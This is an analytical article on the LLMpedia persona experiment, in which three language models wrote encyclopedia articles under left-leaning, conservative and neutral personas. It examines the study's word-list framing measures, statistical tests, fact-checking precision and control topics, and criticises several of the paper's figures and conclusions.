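The last step is to find duplicates that have different names. The program converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of subjects already accepted. If the similarity exceeds 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, the model reads roughly the first 30 words about each and decides whether the two subjects are the same. It should merge "Deutschland" with "Germany" but keep Apple the company separate from the fruit.

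The surviving names join a queue. The model writes an article for each in turn, and the links in that article supply new candidates. LLMpedia shows how one collection by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, grew this way. The root article led to 34 more, those led to 405, and another 560 brought the total to 1,000. The model produced 15,796 links, of which 1,353 reached the queue.

Saeed and Razniewski describe starting each topic from a list of subjects and going at most two steps from the root. The published collections instead start from one article and go three steps out. In either case, the arms on a topic start from the same place but then cover different subjects, because the persona also affects which names the model links and accepts. In the left-leaning version of LLMpedia's *US Civil Rights Movement*, GPT-5-mini kept 42 of the 66 names it linked, compared with 30 of 43 in the conservative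 version and 34 of 37 in the neutral one. The three arms therefore differed in size after one article, and every later article could add to the difference.

### The three personas and where they enter

The personas are only two to four sentences long:

- The scientific-neutral persona is an instruction to write in an evidence-based way, acknowledge uncertainty, prefer claims with empirical support and avoid advocacy.
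- The left-leaning persona is an instruction to foreground structural inequality and marginalised perspectives, stress social impact and access, and present developments in terms of equity, power and underrepresented voices.
- The conservative persona is an instruction to emphasise institutional continuity, traditional values and the established social order, and to present developments in terms of stability, heritage and the preservation of proven structures.

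None of the personas mentions a party, a policy or a position on any of the topics. They also describe particular kinds of left and right. The conservative persona is a traditionalist with no stated view on free markets or low taxes, and the left-leaning one has no stated view on public ownership. Different wording could produce different articles. Even the neutral arm has its own persona instruction, so the experiment can't show how the models lean without one.

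The persona goes into the system prompt, but Saeed and Razniewski give slightly different accounts of which requests include it. In the main text, they say that they added it at all stages of the topic runs and that it affects the outlines, prose, links and filtering. In the appendix, they also refer to every stage but then name only writing, filtering and the decision on duplicates.

The articles suggest that GPT-5-mini, at least, drafted its outlines under the persona. The conservative article on the civil rights movement has a section called "Legacy, Continuing Issues, and Conservative Perspectives", and another heading includes "Social Stability Concerns". The model is not allowed to add or rename headings while writing, so unless it broke that rule, these headings came from the outline.

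The standard writing prompt also requires "professional, neutral paragraphs" under each heading, which conflicts with two of the personas. A model in the left-leaning arm, for example, must foreground inequality while staying neutral. The requirement is the same in all three arms, so it isn't a confound, but it probably weakens the personas. The experiment is therefore best understood as testing how far they tilt an article that is still supposed to sound like an encyclopedia. That is arguably closer to the charge against Grokipedia than a test of openly partisan essays would be.

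### Topics, models and controls

Saeed and Razniewski chose two topics on which they expected the personas to matter, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. In their demonstration paper of September 2026, they explain that a persona can affect whether an article on colonisation foregrounds the perspective of the colonisers or the colonised. Ancient Babylon is the control, a topic on which a political persona should make no political difference. If the left-leaning persona raised the count of left-wing vocabulary as much for Babylon as for civil rights, the count would be a poor sign of how the model treats contested politics.

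GPT-5-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about every topic under every persona. (The DeepSeek version is the March 2025 one in the research paper, but the later V3.2 in the demonstration paper and on the website.) Three models, three topics and three personas make 27 combinations, or cells, with 1,000 articles in each, for a total of about 27,000. Using three models shows whether an effect occurs in only one of them.

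Babylon is an imperfect control because it has a place in the Bible and in European fantasies about the East, so a persona could change how an article treats it for reasons close to politics. The two later controls were *One Piece*, a Japanese comic and animated series about pirates, and quantum physics. Only GPT-5-mini and Llama wrote about these two. Quantum physics is the cleanest of the three controls. The story of *One Piece* sets freedom against tyranny, which invites political vocabulary.

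All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. This reduces chance variation but doesn't always eliminate it. Each article was written only once per arm, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how much two versions of an article written under the same persona would differ. Instead, it relies on comparisons across many subjects.

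### Comparing the same subject in all three arms

The arms contain partly different subjects, so comparing their averages would mix differences in subject with differences in wording. A left-leaning arm with more articles on massacres would contain the word "massacre" more often, even if its articles described massacres exactly as the conservative arm's did. Saeed and Razniewski therefore looked only at subjects that appear in all three arms, drawing 30 at random for each model and topic. That gives 90 articles for each of the nine combinations of model and topic, or 810 in all, about 3 percent of the 27,000.

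The matching is fairly strict. When the model writes an article, it receives the subject's name, the root topic, the persona and the outline, but not the article that first linked to the subject. So it doesn't matter if the conservative arm reached a Javanese prince through an article on a treaty and the left-leaning arm reached him through one on a rebellion. The outline can differ between arms, but any such difference is part of the persona's effect.

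The matching also limits the test because it leaves out every subject that is missing from any arm. The comparison can measure framing and selection within an article, but not a persona's effect on which subjects get articles, which might be its largest effect.

The measure is a set of 24 fixed framing word lists. Saeed and Razniewski take the words in each list as signs of one way of presenting a subject.

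| Lists written for | Number of lists | Some words from one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonisation | 3 | exploitation, plunder, massacre |
| US civil rights | 4 | segregation, boycott, grassroots |
| Ancient Babylon | 3 | cuneiform, excavation, inscription |
| Politics, economics and war in general | 6 | tradition, family, patriotic |
| Any subject (style and perspective) | 8 | perhaps, possibly, reportedly |

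A program removes the infobox and link brackets, converts the text to lower case, and counts how often words from each list occur per 1,000 words. Unlike the language models and trained classifiers used in some studies of Grokipedia's wording, this method gives an article the same score every time, and readers can check which words are on each list.

The openings of GPT-5-mini's two political articles on the civil rights movement show how the counting works. Both openings are two sentences long. (The evaluation leaves out root articles like these, so the example is only an illustration.)

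| | Left-leaning | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 56 words | 67 words |
| Hits on the progressive civil rights list | segregation, discrimination | marginalized |
| Hits per 1,000 words | 36 | 15 |
| Hits on the conservative civil rights list | states, americans, constitutional, law | americans, states, federalism, law, order, unity |
| Hits per 1,000 words | 71 | 90 |

The difference goes in the expected direction on both lists. In the conservative opening, GPT-5-mini presents the movement as a test of "federalism, rule of law, and civic order", and the list matches most of that phrase. But "states" and "americans" are hits only because the text mentions the United States and African Americans, as almost any article on the subject would. Such words raise the count in every arm. Subtracting one arm from another mostly cancels them out, but they still add noise.

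The program also ignores context. It would count "oppression" as a hit even if an article said that historians had found no evidence of oppression. Several words on the lists, such as "heritage", "equity" and "marginalized", appear in the persona instructions too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Saeed and Razniewski also counted how often particular people and institutions appear in the civil rights articles, and compared the articles' headings, phrases and sentence lengths. For headings, they divided the number two articles share by the total number of distinct headings across the two. If two articles had six headings each and shared two, they would score 2 out of 10, or 0.2. "Historical Roots" and "Historical Background" would count as different headings, so trivial rewording can produce a low score.

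### From word counts to signed ranks

Two articles can differ because of chance wording. Saeed and Razniewski used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test to find out whether a persona shifts the count consistently. For each subject, the test takes the difference in hits per 1,000 words between the articles written under two personas. It then checks whether the differences across all subjects lie mostly on one side of zero.

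The following numbers are invented. They show hits on the list of words critical of colonialism for six subjects, whereas the experiment used 30.

| Subject | Left-leaning | Conservative | Difference | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 8 in 800 words = 10.0 | 2 in 800 = 2.5 | +7.5 | +5 |
| Plantation | 6 in 800 = 7.5 | 2 in 1,000 = 2.0 | +5.5 | +4 |
| Governor | 5 in 1,000 = 5.0 | 2 in 800 = 2.5 | +2.5 | +3 |
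| Sultan | 1 in 800 = 1.25 | 3 in 1,000 = 3.0 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Port | 4 in 800 = 5.0 | 4 in 1,000 = 4.0 | +1.0 | +1 |
| Botanist | 0 in 900 = 0 | 0 in 850 = 0 | 0 | none |

The two articles on the port have four hits each, but the conservative one is longer, so its rate is lower. The botanist pair is dropped because its difference is zero. The other five differences are ranked by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. Each rank is then given the sign of its difference. The positive ranks add up to 13 and the negative ones to 2.

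Using ranks keeps one extreme article from determining the result. If the article on the rebellion had ten times as many hits, its rank would still be 5.

If the persona had no effect, each of the five differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways to assign the signs. The negative ranks add up to 2 or less in three of them (no negative rank, only rank 1, or only rank 2), and the positive ranks do so in another three. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven, is therefore 6/32, or about 0.19. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so these five subjects aren't enough.

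Saeed and Razniewski also calculate the size of each effect by dividing the difference between the two rank sums by their total. Here that is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. A value of 1 would mean every difference pointed towards the left-leaning arm, and 0 would mean the two sums were equal.

### Why the threshold is 0.000077

The experiment involves many such tests. Three models wrote about three topics, there are three ways to pair the personas (conservative with left-leaning, conservative with neutral, and left-leaning with neutral), and each pair gets a test on all 24 lists:

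3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648

If the personas had no effect, about 32 of the 648 tests would still look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/648, or about 0.000077. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm among the 648 tests at 5 percent or less.

The experiment tests every topic with all 24 word lists, including those written for other topics, so it checks articles on Martin Luther King's allies for words about Babylonian tablets. Leaving out the lists written for other topics would reduce the number of tests to 468 and raise the significance threshold to about 0.000107, which is not much more lenient.

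A result can meet a threshold this low only if enough subjects have different rates in the two arms. The strongest possible result is that all the differences point the same way. With *n* nonzero differences, this happens in only 2 of the 2ⁿ ways to assign the signs, one for each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Subjects with a difference | Smallest possible p-value | Below 0.000077? |
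|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | no |
| 10 | 0.00195 | no |
| 14 | 0.000122 | no |
| 15 | 0.000061 | yes |
| 30 | 0.000000002 | yes |

At least 15 of the 30 subjects must therefore show a difference, and if only 15 do, all 15 differences must point the same way. When some differences are zero or equal in size, statistical software often uses an approximation that raises the minimum to about 21 subjects. Saeed and Razniewski don't say which version they used. Even if all 30 subjects differ, the ranks in the weaker direction can make up only about a tenth of the total, compared with nearly three tenths under the usual 0.05 threshold.

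These requirements make the significant results hard to explain as chance, but they also make a non-significant result weak evidence that there is no effect. Suppose the words on a list occur in only 12 of the 30 subjects, and the left-leaning article has more of them every time. The test could not count this pattern as significant, even though it is consistent. This matters most for the controls, where political words are rare and the hope is to find no effect. The further controls had a separate analysis, with 360 pairs of articles and its own correction, but again only 30 subjects for each model and topic.

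### The separate fact check

A persona could also change whether the articles are true, which the word lists don't measure, so Saeed and Razniewski also checked claims from the persona articles. They used the same method as for the articles they compared with Grokipedia, with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, as the judge.

Each claim the judge extracts from an article must state a single fact and make sense by itself. The judge skips opinions and vague statements. A program then fetches the Wikipedia article on the subject, using only the subject's name. If it searched for the claims, a false claim could lead it to a page that repeats the same mistake. The project has a second source of evidence, built around 133 selected websites, for subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, but the comparison of personas uses only Wikipedia.

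The judge gives each claim one of three verdicts. For example, the claim that a school opened in 1920 is supported if Wikipedia gives the same year and refuted if Wikipedia gives 1850. If Wikipedia only says that the school is in Paris, the evidence is insufficient, because a missing date doesn't contradict the claim. The judge's instructions stress this last rule, and a program changes a verdict from refuted to insufficient if the judge's own explanation says that the evidence doesn't mention the point. The program changed 2.3 percent of the judge's initial refuted verdicts.

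These verdicts also give a measure called precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of supported and refuted claims. If six of an article's claims are supported, one is refuted and three can't be checked, its true rate is 60 percent and its precision is 6/7, or 86 percent. Saeed and Razniewski compare the personas mainly by precision. A persona that led a model to add many claims too obscure for Wikipedia would lower the true rate but not change precision.

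To check the judge, a human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88 percent of them. Agreement was lowest for refuted claims, at 82 percent. The claims came from the project's general encyclopedia, not the persona arms, so the check doesn't show whether the judge treats left-leaning and conservative prose alike.

The published counts imply that the fact check covered 100 articles in each cell. Unlike the articles in the framing test, these don't seem to have been matched by subject. For GPT-5-mini's articles on Babylon, Wikipedia covered 67 subjects in the conservative arm, 75 in the left-leaning arm and 71 in the neutral arm. If the judge had checked the same 100 subjects in every arm, these numbers would be equal. Differences in subject could therefore create or mask a small difference in precision between two personas.

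The fact check also can't detect omissions, as Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge. An article on a colonial governor could leave out a massacre he ordered and still reach a precision of 100 percent, if its claims about his birth, career and harbour works were all correct.

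## What did the persona experiment find, and how far does it hold?

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article emphasises, but not how often it is right. On both contested topics, the left-leaning articles used more left-wing and less right-wing vocabulary, as the lists define it, than the conservative ones. The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicts hardly changed. The evidence for a change of emphasis is strong, although the typical effect is probably smaller and less clearly political than the headline figures suggest. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the main measure leaves out every claim that Wikipedia can't settle.

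### The Malay people under three personas

GPT-5-mini wrote about the Malay people under all three personas within the Dutch colonisation topic. All three versions contain the same basic facts, including the Malays' Austronesian origins, the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, and contact with the Dutch East India Company. The left-leaning version has more about kinship, customary law and rulers, the conservative one more about trade and religion, and the neutral one more about archaeology and scholarship. Saeed and Razniewski count 13 hits from left-wing lists in the left-leaning version and 2 in the neutral one.

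A reader could find no mistakes in two of these versions and still get a different idea from each of what matters about the Malays. The versions differ in content as well as wording. *FrameRef* (2026), a dataset of claims restated in several ways, uses "framing" only for changes in presentation that leave a claim's content the same. By that definition, replacing a paragraph on trade with one on customary law is a difference in selection rather than framing. The word lists pick up both kinds of difference and can't separate them.

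The count of 13 is also weaker evidence than it looks. One of the highlighted words, "rulers", is on the list about kings and battles, and in the experiment's tests the conservative articles use more of that list's words. Saeed and Razniewski also picked this subject as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

Llama's versions are harder to tell apart. LLMpedia's *Malay* articles from the left-leaning and conservative arms both begin by introducing an ethnic group native to Southeast Asia, then turn to its role during Dutch colonisation. The conservative opening mentions a "rich cultural heritage", and "heritage" is a word from the conservative persona's instruction. But Llama used the same phrase in the neutral version, so it is more likely typical of Llama's writing than an effect of the persona.

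### Thirty-seven significant results

The personas had some effect. Of the 648 tests on the three original topics, 37 were significant after the Bonferroni correction, whereas chance alone would produce an average of only 0.05 significant results. The 37 are 5.7 percent of the tests, about the share that chance would produce at the ordinary 5 percent threshold, but the corrected threshold is much stricter.

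The 37 results are not independent, because many of the tests use the same articles and the lists overlap. For example, "equity" and "marginalized" are on both the progressive civil rights list and the general left-wing list, so a few extra uses of these words can raise both scores.

Saeed and Razniewski detail the 21 results that show a difference of at least one hit per 1,000 words on a list they consider relevant to the topic. Eight compare the left-leaning arm directly with the conservative one.

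| Topic | Word list | Higher arm | Difference per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonisation | Critical of colonialism | Left-leaning | 5.62 |
| Dutch colonisation | General left-wing | Left-leaning | 3.50 |
| Dutch colonisation | Kings, generals and battles | Conservative | 2.06 |
| US civil rights | Progressive civil rights | Left-leaning | 4.59 |
| US civil rights | General left-wing | Left-leaning | 4.56 |
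| US civil rights | Established leaders and institutions | Conservative | 1.79 |
| US civil rights | Conservative civil rights | Conservative | 1.24 |
| Ancient Babylon | Kings, generals and battles | Conservative | 2.80 |

All eight differences go in the direction expected from the personas. The largest is about five extra words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" in an article of 800 to 1,000 words, which an attentive reader would probably notice.

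Two figures in the paper's summary don't match its detailed results. According to the summary, conservative articles on Dutch colonisation shift towards the language of development by 2.3 hits. In the detailed results, 2.27 is the conservative arm's lead over the neutral arm on the general right-wing list, which includes words such as "tradition" and "order". Its lead on the list of development words is only 1.19. The summary also gives the left-leaning arm 1.8 more hits for grassroots organisers on civil rights, but the matching figure, 1.79, is the conservative arm's lead on established leaders and institutions. The detailed results include no significant difference for grassroots organisers. The general finding still holds, but part of it has less support than the summary suggests.

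### Is 5.6 a typical effect?

The difference of 5.62 comes from 30 pairs of articles by a single model, unnamed in the published results. Across all three models, the left-leaning articles on Dutch colonisation average 3.5 hits on the critical list per 1,000 words, and the conservative ones average 2.1. The pooled difference is 1.4, or little more than one word per article.

These two numbers also give the average difference for the other two models. Each model contributes 30 subjects, so the pooled difference is the plain average of the three models' differences, which must add up to 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Since one of them is 5.62, the other two add up to 4.2 − 5.62 = −1.42, an average of about −0.7. The same calculation works for other lists. In the following table, a positive number means a difference in the expected direction.

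| Topic and word list | One model | All three pooled | Implied average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch colonisation, critical of colonialism | 5.62 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Dutch colonisation, general left-wing | 3.50 | 1.2 | about 0 |
| US civil rights, progressive | 4.59 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| US civil rights, conservative | 1.24 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If both sets of figures are right, one model produced practically the whole effect on the first three lists, and the other two used about as much of this vocabulary under either political persona. Only the conservative civil rights list shows a similar difference across the models. The experiment used three models mainly to check whether an effect occurs in more than one of them, and the effect on the first three lists would fail that check.

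Another possibility is that the pooled averages and the individual results come from different calculations. There is some reason to suspect this, because on the progressive civil rights list the neutral arm leads the conservative arm by 5.44 in one model but by only 0.2 in the pooled averages. If the calculations were the same, the other two models would have to show a sizeable difference in the opposite direction. A breakdown by model would settle the question. Until someone publishes one, 5.6 is best read as the largest effect a persona had on this vocabulary in any model, and 1.4 as the better guide to a persona's usual effect.

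### Who appears in the civil rights articles

The persona also affected which people and institutions the models mentioned. In the pooled results for the three models, activists' names appeared most often in the left-leaning arm, and the names of presidents and Congress appeared most often in the conservative arm. The numbers below show the difference in mentions per 1,000 words between the arms where each name appeared most and least often.

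| Most frequent in the left-leaning arm | Difference | Most frequent in the conservative arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malcolm | 1.42 | Lincoln | 1.61 |
| SNCC (a student civil rights group) | 1.08 | Congress | 1.34 |
| Panthers | 0.94 | Kennedy | 1.18 |
| Rustin | 0.83 | constitutional | 0.95 |
| Fannie | 0.71 | Johnson | 0.72 |

These counts are easier to interpret than most of the vocabulary scores. An article that repeatedly mentions Malcolm X and Fannie Lou Hamer gives a different account of the movement than one that repeatedly mentions Lincoln and Kennedy, even if every sentence in both is true. Because both articles cover the same subject, the difference can't come from one arm having more biographies of activists.

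The results for individual names can mislead because the program counts single words. For example, "congress" also matches the Congress of Racial Equality, an activist group, and "lincoln" matches the Lincoln Memorial, where Martin Luther King gave his most famous speech. The table lists only the names with the largest differences, and Saeed and Razniewski report no separate test for each one. The significant result is for the whole list of established leaders and institutions.

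### New headings, but not only on political topics

GPT-5-mini changed almost all of its section headings from one persona to another, with an average overlap between 0.02 and 0.06 for two versions of an article. Two six-heading outlines that shared just one heading would score 1/11, or 0.09, so many of GPT-5-mini's pairs must have shared none. Llama kept most of its headings, with an average overlap between 0.77 and 0.98. Saeed and Razniewski report no figures for DeepSeek.

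This is good evidence that models respond to a persona in different ways. In GPT-5-mini's articles, some of the change in emphasis could come from the outline. Llama usually wrote under the same headings whatever the persona, so any change had to come mainly from the text under them. Llama's headings may also be less informative. For example, its neutral article on the Malays has a section called "Introduction to Malay", a formula that would fit any subject under any persona.

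However, the change in GPT-5-mini's headings is poor evidence of a political effect. The overlap in headings between the left-leaning and conservative arms was 0.02 on civil rights, 0.04 on Dutch colonisation and 0.03 on Babylon, the control topic, so the model rewrote its outlines just as thoroughly on the control as on the other two. Llama's headings changed most on Babylon (0.77 overlap) and least on civil rights (0.98), the reverse of what one would expect if political disagreement drove the changes. GPT-5-mini might produce new headings after any change to its instructions, even a politically meaningless one, but nobody tested this.

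The texts also share few phrases. Of all the different three-word phrases in two versions of an article, 4 to 17 percent appear in both. The use of common words such as "the" and "of" stayed nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that the model's underlying style survives the persona. That is plausible, but we can't tell how distinctive this similarity is without the same figure for articles by two different models.

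### Did the control topics stay neutral?

Babylon was supposed to show no political effect, but six of the 21 detailed results are for Babylon. One of those six is the largest difference on any of the three original topics, with the left-leaning arm using 6.03 more words per 1,000 from the list on myth and the Bible than the neutral arm.

Saeed and Razniewski reply that differences in the contested political vocabulary largely disappeared on the control topics. The six effects are on lists about mythology, scholarship, and kings and battles, where differences such as a few more mentions of Marduk are hard to read as a party-political lean. The mythology list also includes "ancient" and "babylonian", so part of the 6.03 may come from how often an article repeats the name of its topic.

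The reply is less convincing for the list of kings and battles. The conservative arm leads the left-leaning one on this list by 2.06 on Dutch colonisation and by 2.80 on Babylon. If the first difference is evidence that the conservative persona favours a history of great men, the second is too. Left and right have often disagreed about whether to tell history through rulers or through ordinary people. The conservative persona seems to have shown the same preference on both topics, and Babylon was a less neutral control than intended.

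Two further controls, quantum physics and the pirate comic *One Piece*, produced only 6 significant results. Saeed and Razniewski compare this with the 37 from the original topics and infer that personas mainly change the framing where a subject invites political disagreement. But the two numbers come from different numbers of tests, and the paper gives no total for the further controls. Two topics, two models and three pairs of personas make 12 combinations. Eight of the word lists suit any subject, and the full set has 24, which gives these limits:

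| | Significant results | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original topics | 37 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648 | 5.7% |
| Further controls, with 8 lists | 6 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 6.3% |
| Further controls, with 24 lists | 6 | 12 × 24 = 288 | 2.1% |

If there were 96 control tests, the share with significant results would be slightly higher than for the original topics. A total of 288 is more likely, because five of the six significant results are on the general political lists, which are not among the eight. In that case, the share for the controls is a little over a third of the share for the original topics. The threshold for significance would also have been more lenient than in the main experiment, so the lower share counts in favour of Saeed and Razniewski's interpretation, but the contrast is much weaker than 37 against 6.

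The two controls also produced very different results. In quantum physics, the only significant difference was that GPT-5-mini's left-leaning articles used words such as "scientific" and "empirical" more than its neutral ones. None of the contested political word lists showed a significant difference. This is the clearest support for the idea that a persona needs suitable material to have an effect, although differences in words that rarely occur in physics articles would have been unlikely to reach significance anyway.

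*One Piece* had the other five. The following differences are all on the same general left-wing list.

| Topic | Left-leaning arm's lead over the conservative arm |
|---|---|
| Dutch colonisation | 3.50 |
| US civil rights | 4.56 |
| *One Piece*, Llama | 7.57 |
| *One Piece*, GPT-5-mini | 8.54 |

GPT-5-mini's lead over the neutral arm was even larger, at 10.30. Saeed and Razniewski call the size of these differences mechanical, because a broad list gets more hits than a narrow one. The list's breadth explains why the figures for *One Piece*, a pirate comic, are higher than those for the list critical of colonialism, but not why the same broad list gives a much larger difference for *One Piece* than for the civil rights movement.

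They also suggest that the comic's story of freedom against tyranny gives the personas material to slant. That may well be true, but they chose *One Piece* as a subject that the personas would have no obvious way to slant, and called it ideologically suggestive only after the results were in. A simpler reading is that the left-leaning persona adds words such as "marginalized" and "social" to any subject that involves people and conflict, and quantum physics involves little of either.

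### What the word lists count

Many of the words on the lists have ordinary uses that have nothing to do with the lean they are supposed to indicate.

| Word | List | An innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| dr, king | Conservative civil rights | Dr Martin Luther King |
| march | Progressive civil rights | in March 1965 |
| white | Progressive civil rights | the White House |
| trade | Favourable to colonialism | the spice trade |
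| occupation | Critical of colonialism | the Japanese occupation |
| general | Kings, generals and battles | the governor-general |

Whenever an article names the movement's best-known leader, his name therefore counts as conservative vocabulary. The phrase "In March 1965" counts as a progressive hit, while the sentence "Police clubbed the marchers" contains no hits.

For example, a passage in the Malaysia article from LLMpedia's neutral arm says that the Dutch "established trade agreements" and "introduced new crops", which together give three hits on the list favourable to colonialism. It then describes the exploitation of local labour and the use of forced labour, which gives two hits on the critical list. The count is therefore three to two in the colonisers' favour, although most readers would take the first statements as plain description and the later ones as an accusation.

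Such hits don't cancel out between the arms when a persona changes what the article is about. If the conservative persona makes a model write more about commerce, the articles will look more favourable to colonialism, even if they describe the commerce as robbery.

Five words from the conservative persona's instruction ("traditional", "values", "order", "stability" and "heritage") are on the general right-wing list, and three from the left-leaning one ("marginalized", "social" and "equity") are on the general left-wing list. A model can therefore raise its score by repeating its instructions, without otherwise treating the subject differently. The persona has still changed the article, but much less deeply than if the model had chosen different facts. Repetition can also count for the wrong side, because the word "institutional", from the conservative instruction, is on the progressive civil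 rights list, presumably because of "institutional racism".

This weakens the results on the general lists, including those for *One Piece*. The result on the list critical of colonialism is more reliable. The left-leaning instruction is about inequality and marginalised perspectives and doesn't contain "plunder", "massacre" or "exploitation", so the model didn't copy those words from it.

There is still a good case for lists like these, because anyone can read them, object to "king" and "march", delete both words and rerun the count on the published articles. Saeed and Razniewski chose not to have software add related words, because readers could not easily have checked why each word was there. A language model used as a judge could probably tell Dr King from a Babylonian king, but its faults are harder to find and remove. The four judges that Vlahos and colleagues used for Grokipedia gave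 an article the same rating only about a quarter of the time, and a judge may also lean politically.

The weakness is that Saeed and Razniewski filled the lists according to their own idea of left-wing and right-wing language. In a study of AI-generated text, Rozado instead used two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats and Republicans use at different rates in Congress. These phrases are chosen because politicians actually use them, and pairs of words are less ambiguous than single words. But the method works only for subjects with a large body of partisan speech. Members of Congress say little about the Dutch East India Company, so that topic would need another set of partisan texts or a list written by hand.

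### Were the articles equally accurate?

Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between any two personas with the same model and topic. The largest gap was between the conservative and neutral personas in DeepSeek's articles on Babylon. The left-leaning and conservative personas were never more than 2.2 points apart. Across the nine combinations of model and topic, the left-leaning articles had higher precision in four, the conservative articles had higher precision in three, and they tied in two.

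This suggests that neither political persona made the models contradict Wikipedia more often. But precision excludes unverifiable claims, and their share varied far more than precision did. GPT-5-mini's articles on Dutch colonisation show the difference between the two measures.

| | Conservative | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Claims that Wikipedia contradicts | 0.6% | 0.7% |
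| Claims that Wikipedia can't settle | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| Claims that Wikipedia supports (true rate) | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The two arms are almost equal in precision, but their true rates are 8.6 points apart. The left-leaning persona's prompt calls for underrepresented voices, and Wikipedia may have less about those people, so the extra unverifiable claims could be correct but obscure. The model could also have invented plausible details about them. The fact check can't distinguish these explanations. If half of the unverifiable claims in each arm were false, about 90 percent of all claims in the conservative arm would be true, compared with 85 percent in the left-leaning arm, and precision would not show this difference.

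The left-leaning arm had more unverifiable claims in six of the nine combinations, which could easily be chance, and fewer in DeepSeek's and Llama's articles on civil rights. The arms also contain different subjects, and the comparison on Dutch colonisation rests on only 67 conservative and 62 left-leaning articles. These results don't establish that a left-leaning persona makes a model less truthful, or that a persona leaves truthfulness unchanged.

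The biggest difference in unverifiable claims was 13.5 percentage points, again in DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, where the share was 20.0 percent in the conservative arm and 33.5 percent in the neutral one. Politics is an unlikely explanation, and a technical failure may have affected the result. The neutral articles were much shorter, at 600 words compared with 834, and Saeed and Razniewski mention that DeepSeek's work on Babylon got stuck in a loop of repeated text.

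The research paper's appendix contains another set of figures for the same 27 combinations of model, topic and persona, based on about three times as many subjects. In this set, Wikipedia contradicts between 4 and 19 percent of claims, compared with at most about 3 percent in the first set. Precision differs by up to 6.8 points between two personas, but by no more than 3.7 points between the two political ones. Neither political persona is consistently more accurate in either set, but the articles' measured accuracy differs a lot between the sets, and the paper doesn't explain why.

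An article can be perfectly accurate and still be unbalanced. Saeed and Razniewski state that their fact check does not measure neutrality or omission, and that an article with high precision can still mislead through how it is organised.

### The subjects that the tests leave out

The tests compare only subjects that appear in all three arms, so they miss most of the persona's influence on which subjects get articles. Suppose the conservative arm had 200 articles on governors and treaties that the left-leaning arm lacked, while the left-leaning arm had 200 on rebels and plantation workers. If the model described the subjects they shared in the same words under both personas, the tests would show no difference between the two encyclopedias, even though they cover colonial history very differently.

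The three arms seem to have diverged in the subjects they covered. In the fact check of Llama's articles on Babylon, Wikipedia covered 90 of the neutral arm's subjects, 81 of the conservative arm's and 68 of the left-leaning arm's, apparently out of 100 for each. The gap of 22 between the neutral and left-leaning arms would be very unlikely if all three samples came from similar lists of subjects. But Saeed and Razniewski don't report how many subjects the arms share, or whether the subjects found in only one arm fit its persona.

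The shared subjects may also be unusual. A subject included under every persona is probably central to the topic, and the model may write about it in a fixed way. The persona might have more influence on an article about a little-known rebel or official, or the model might have so little information that it writes the same few sentences every time. On their institute's website, Saeed and Razniewski describe a measurable shift in political framing "across generated content at scale". But the framing tests cover only about 3 percent of the articles on the original topics, all on subjects that every arm included.

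## Can personas serve as a yardstick for a text of unknown lean?

LLMpedia's models wrote differently under a left-leaning and a conservative persona, but this doesn't show how their articles lean when no stance is set. A model that can write in both voices may usually write in something close to one of them. The persona articles can still help by giving us two points to place an unsteered article between. This works tolerably for one word list at a time, but it isn't yet a reliable measure of political lean, mainly because nobody has established where those two points lie on the political spectrum.

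### Placing a text between the two arms

Suppose we have a score for each political arm, such as hits per 1,000 words on one word list, and a score for the default text, which a model wrote without a political persona. The default text's position is then:

position = (left score − default score) / (left score − conservative score)

A default text that scores the same as the left-leaning arm gets 0, one that scores the same as the conservative arm gets 1, and one halfway between them gets 0.5. This holds whichever arm has the higher score.

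LLMpedia has no arm without a persona, so its neutral arm has to stand in for the default. Saeed and Razniewski give these average scores for Dutch colonisation, with all three models pooled:

| Word list | Left-leaning | Neutral | Conservative | Position of the neutral arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of colonialism | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| Favourable to colonialism | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
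| General left-wing | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| General right-wing | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.36 |

By the critical list, the articles score (3.5 − 2.4)/(3.5 − 2.1) = 1.1/1.4, or 0.79, which is close to the conservative arm. By the favourable list, the same articles score (2.4 − 2.9)/(2.4 − 3.8) = −0.5/−1.4, or 0.36, which is nearer the left-leaning arm.

The neutral articles use relatively little of either side's vocabulary. The two political arms each have 5.9 hits on the two colonial lists combined, and the neutral arm has 5.3. An article that rarely accuses the colonisers resembles the conservative arm on the critical list, and if it also rarely praises them, it resembles the left-leaning arm on the favourable list. So the neutral arm is not really on the line between the other two, and no single position describes it.

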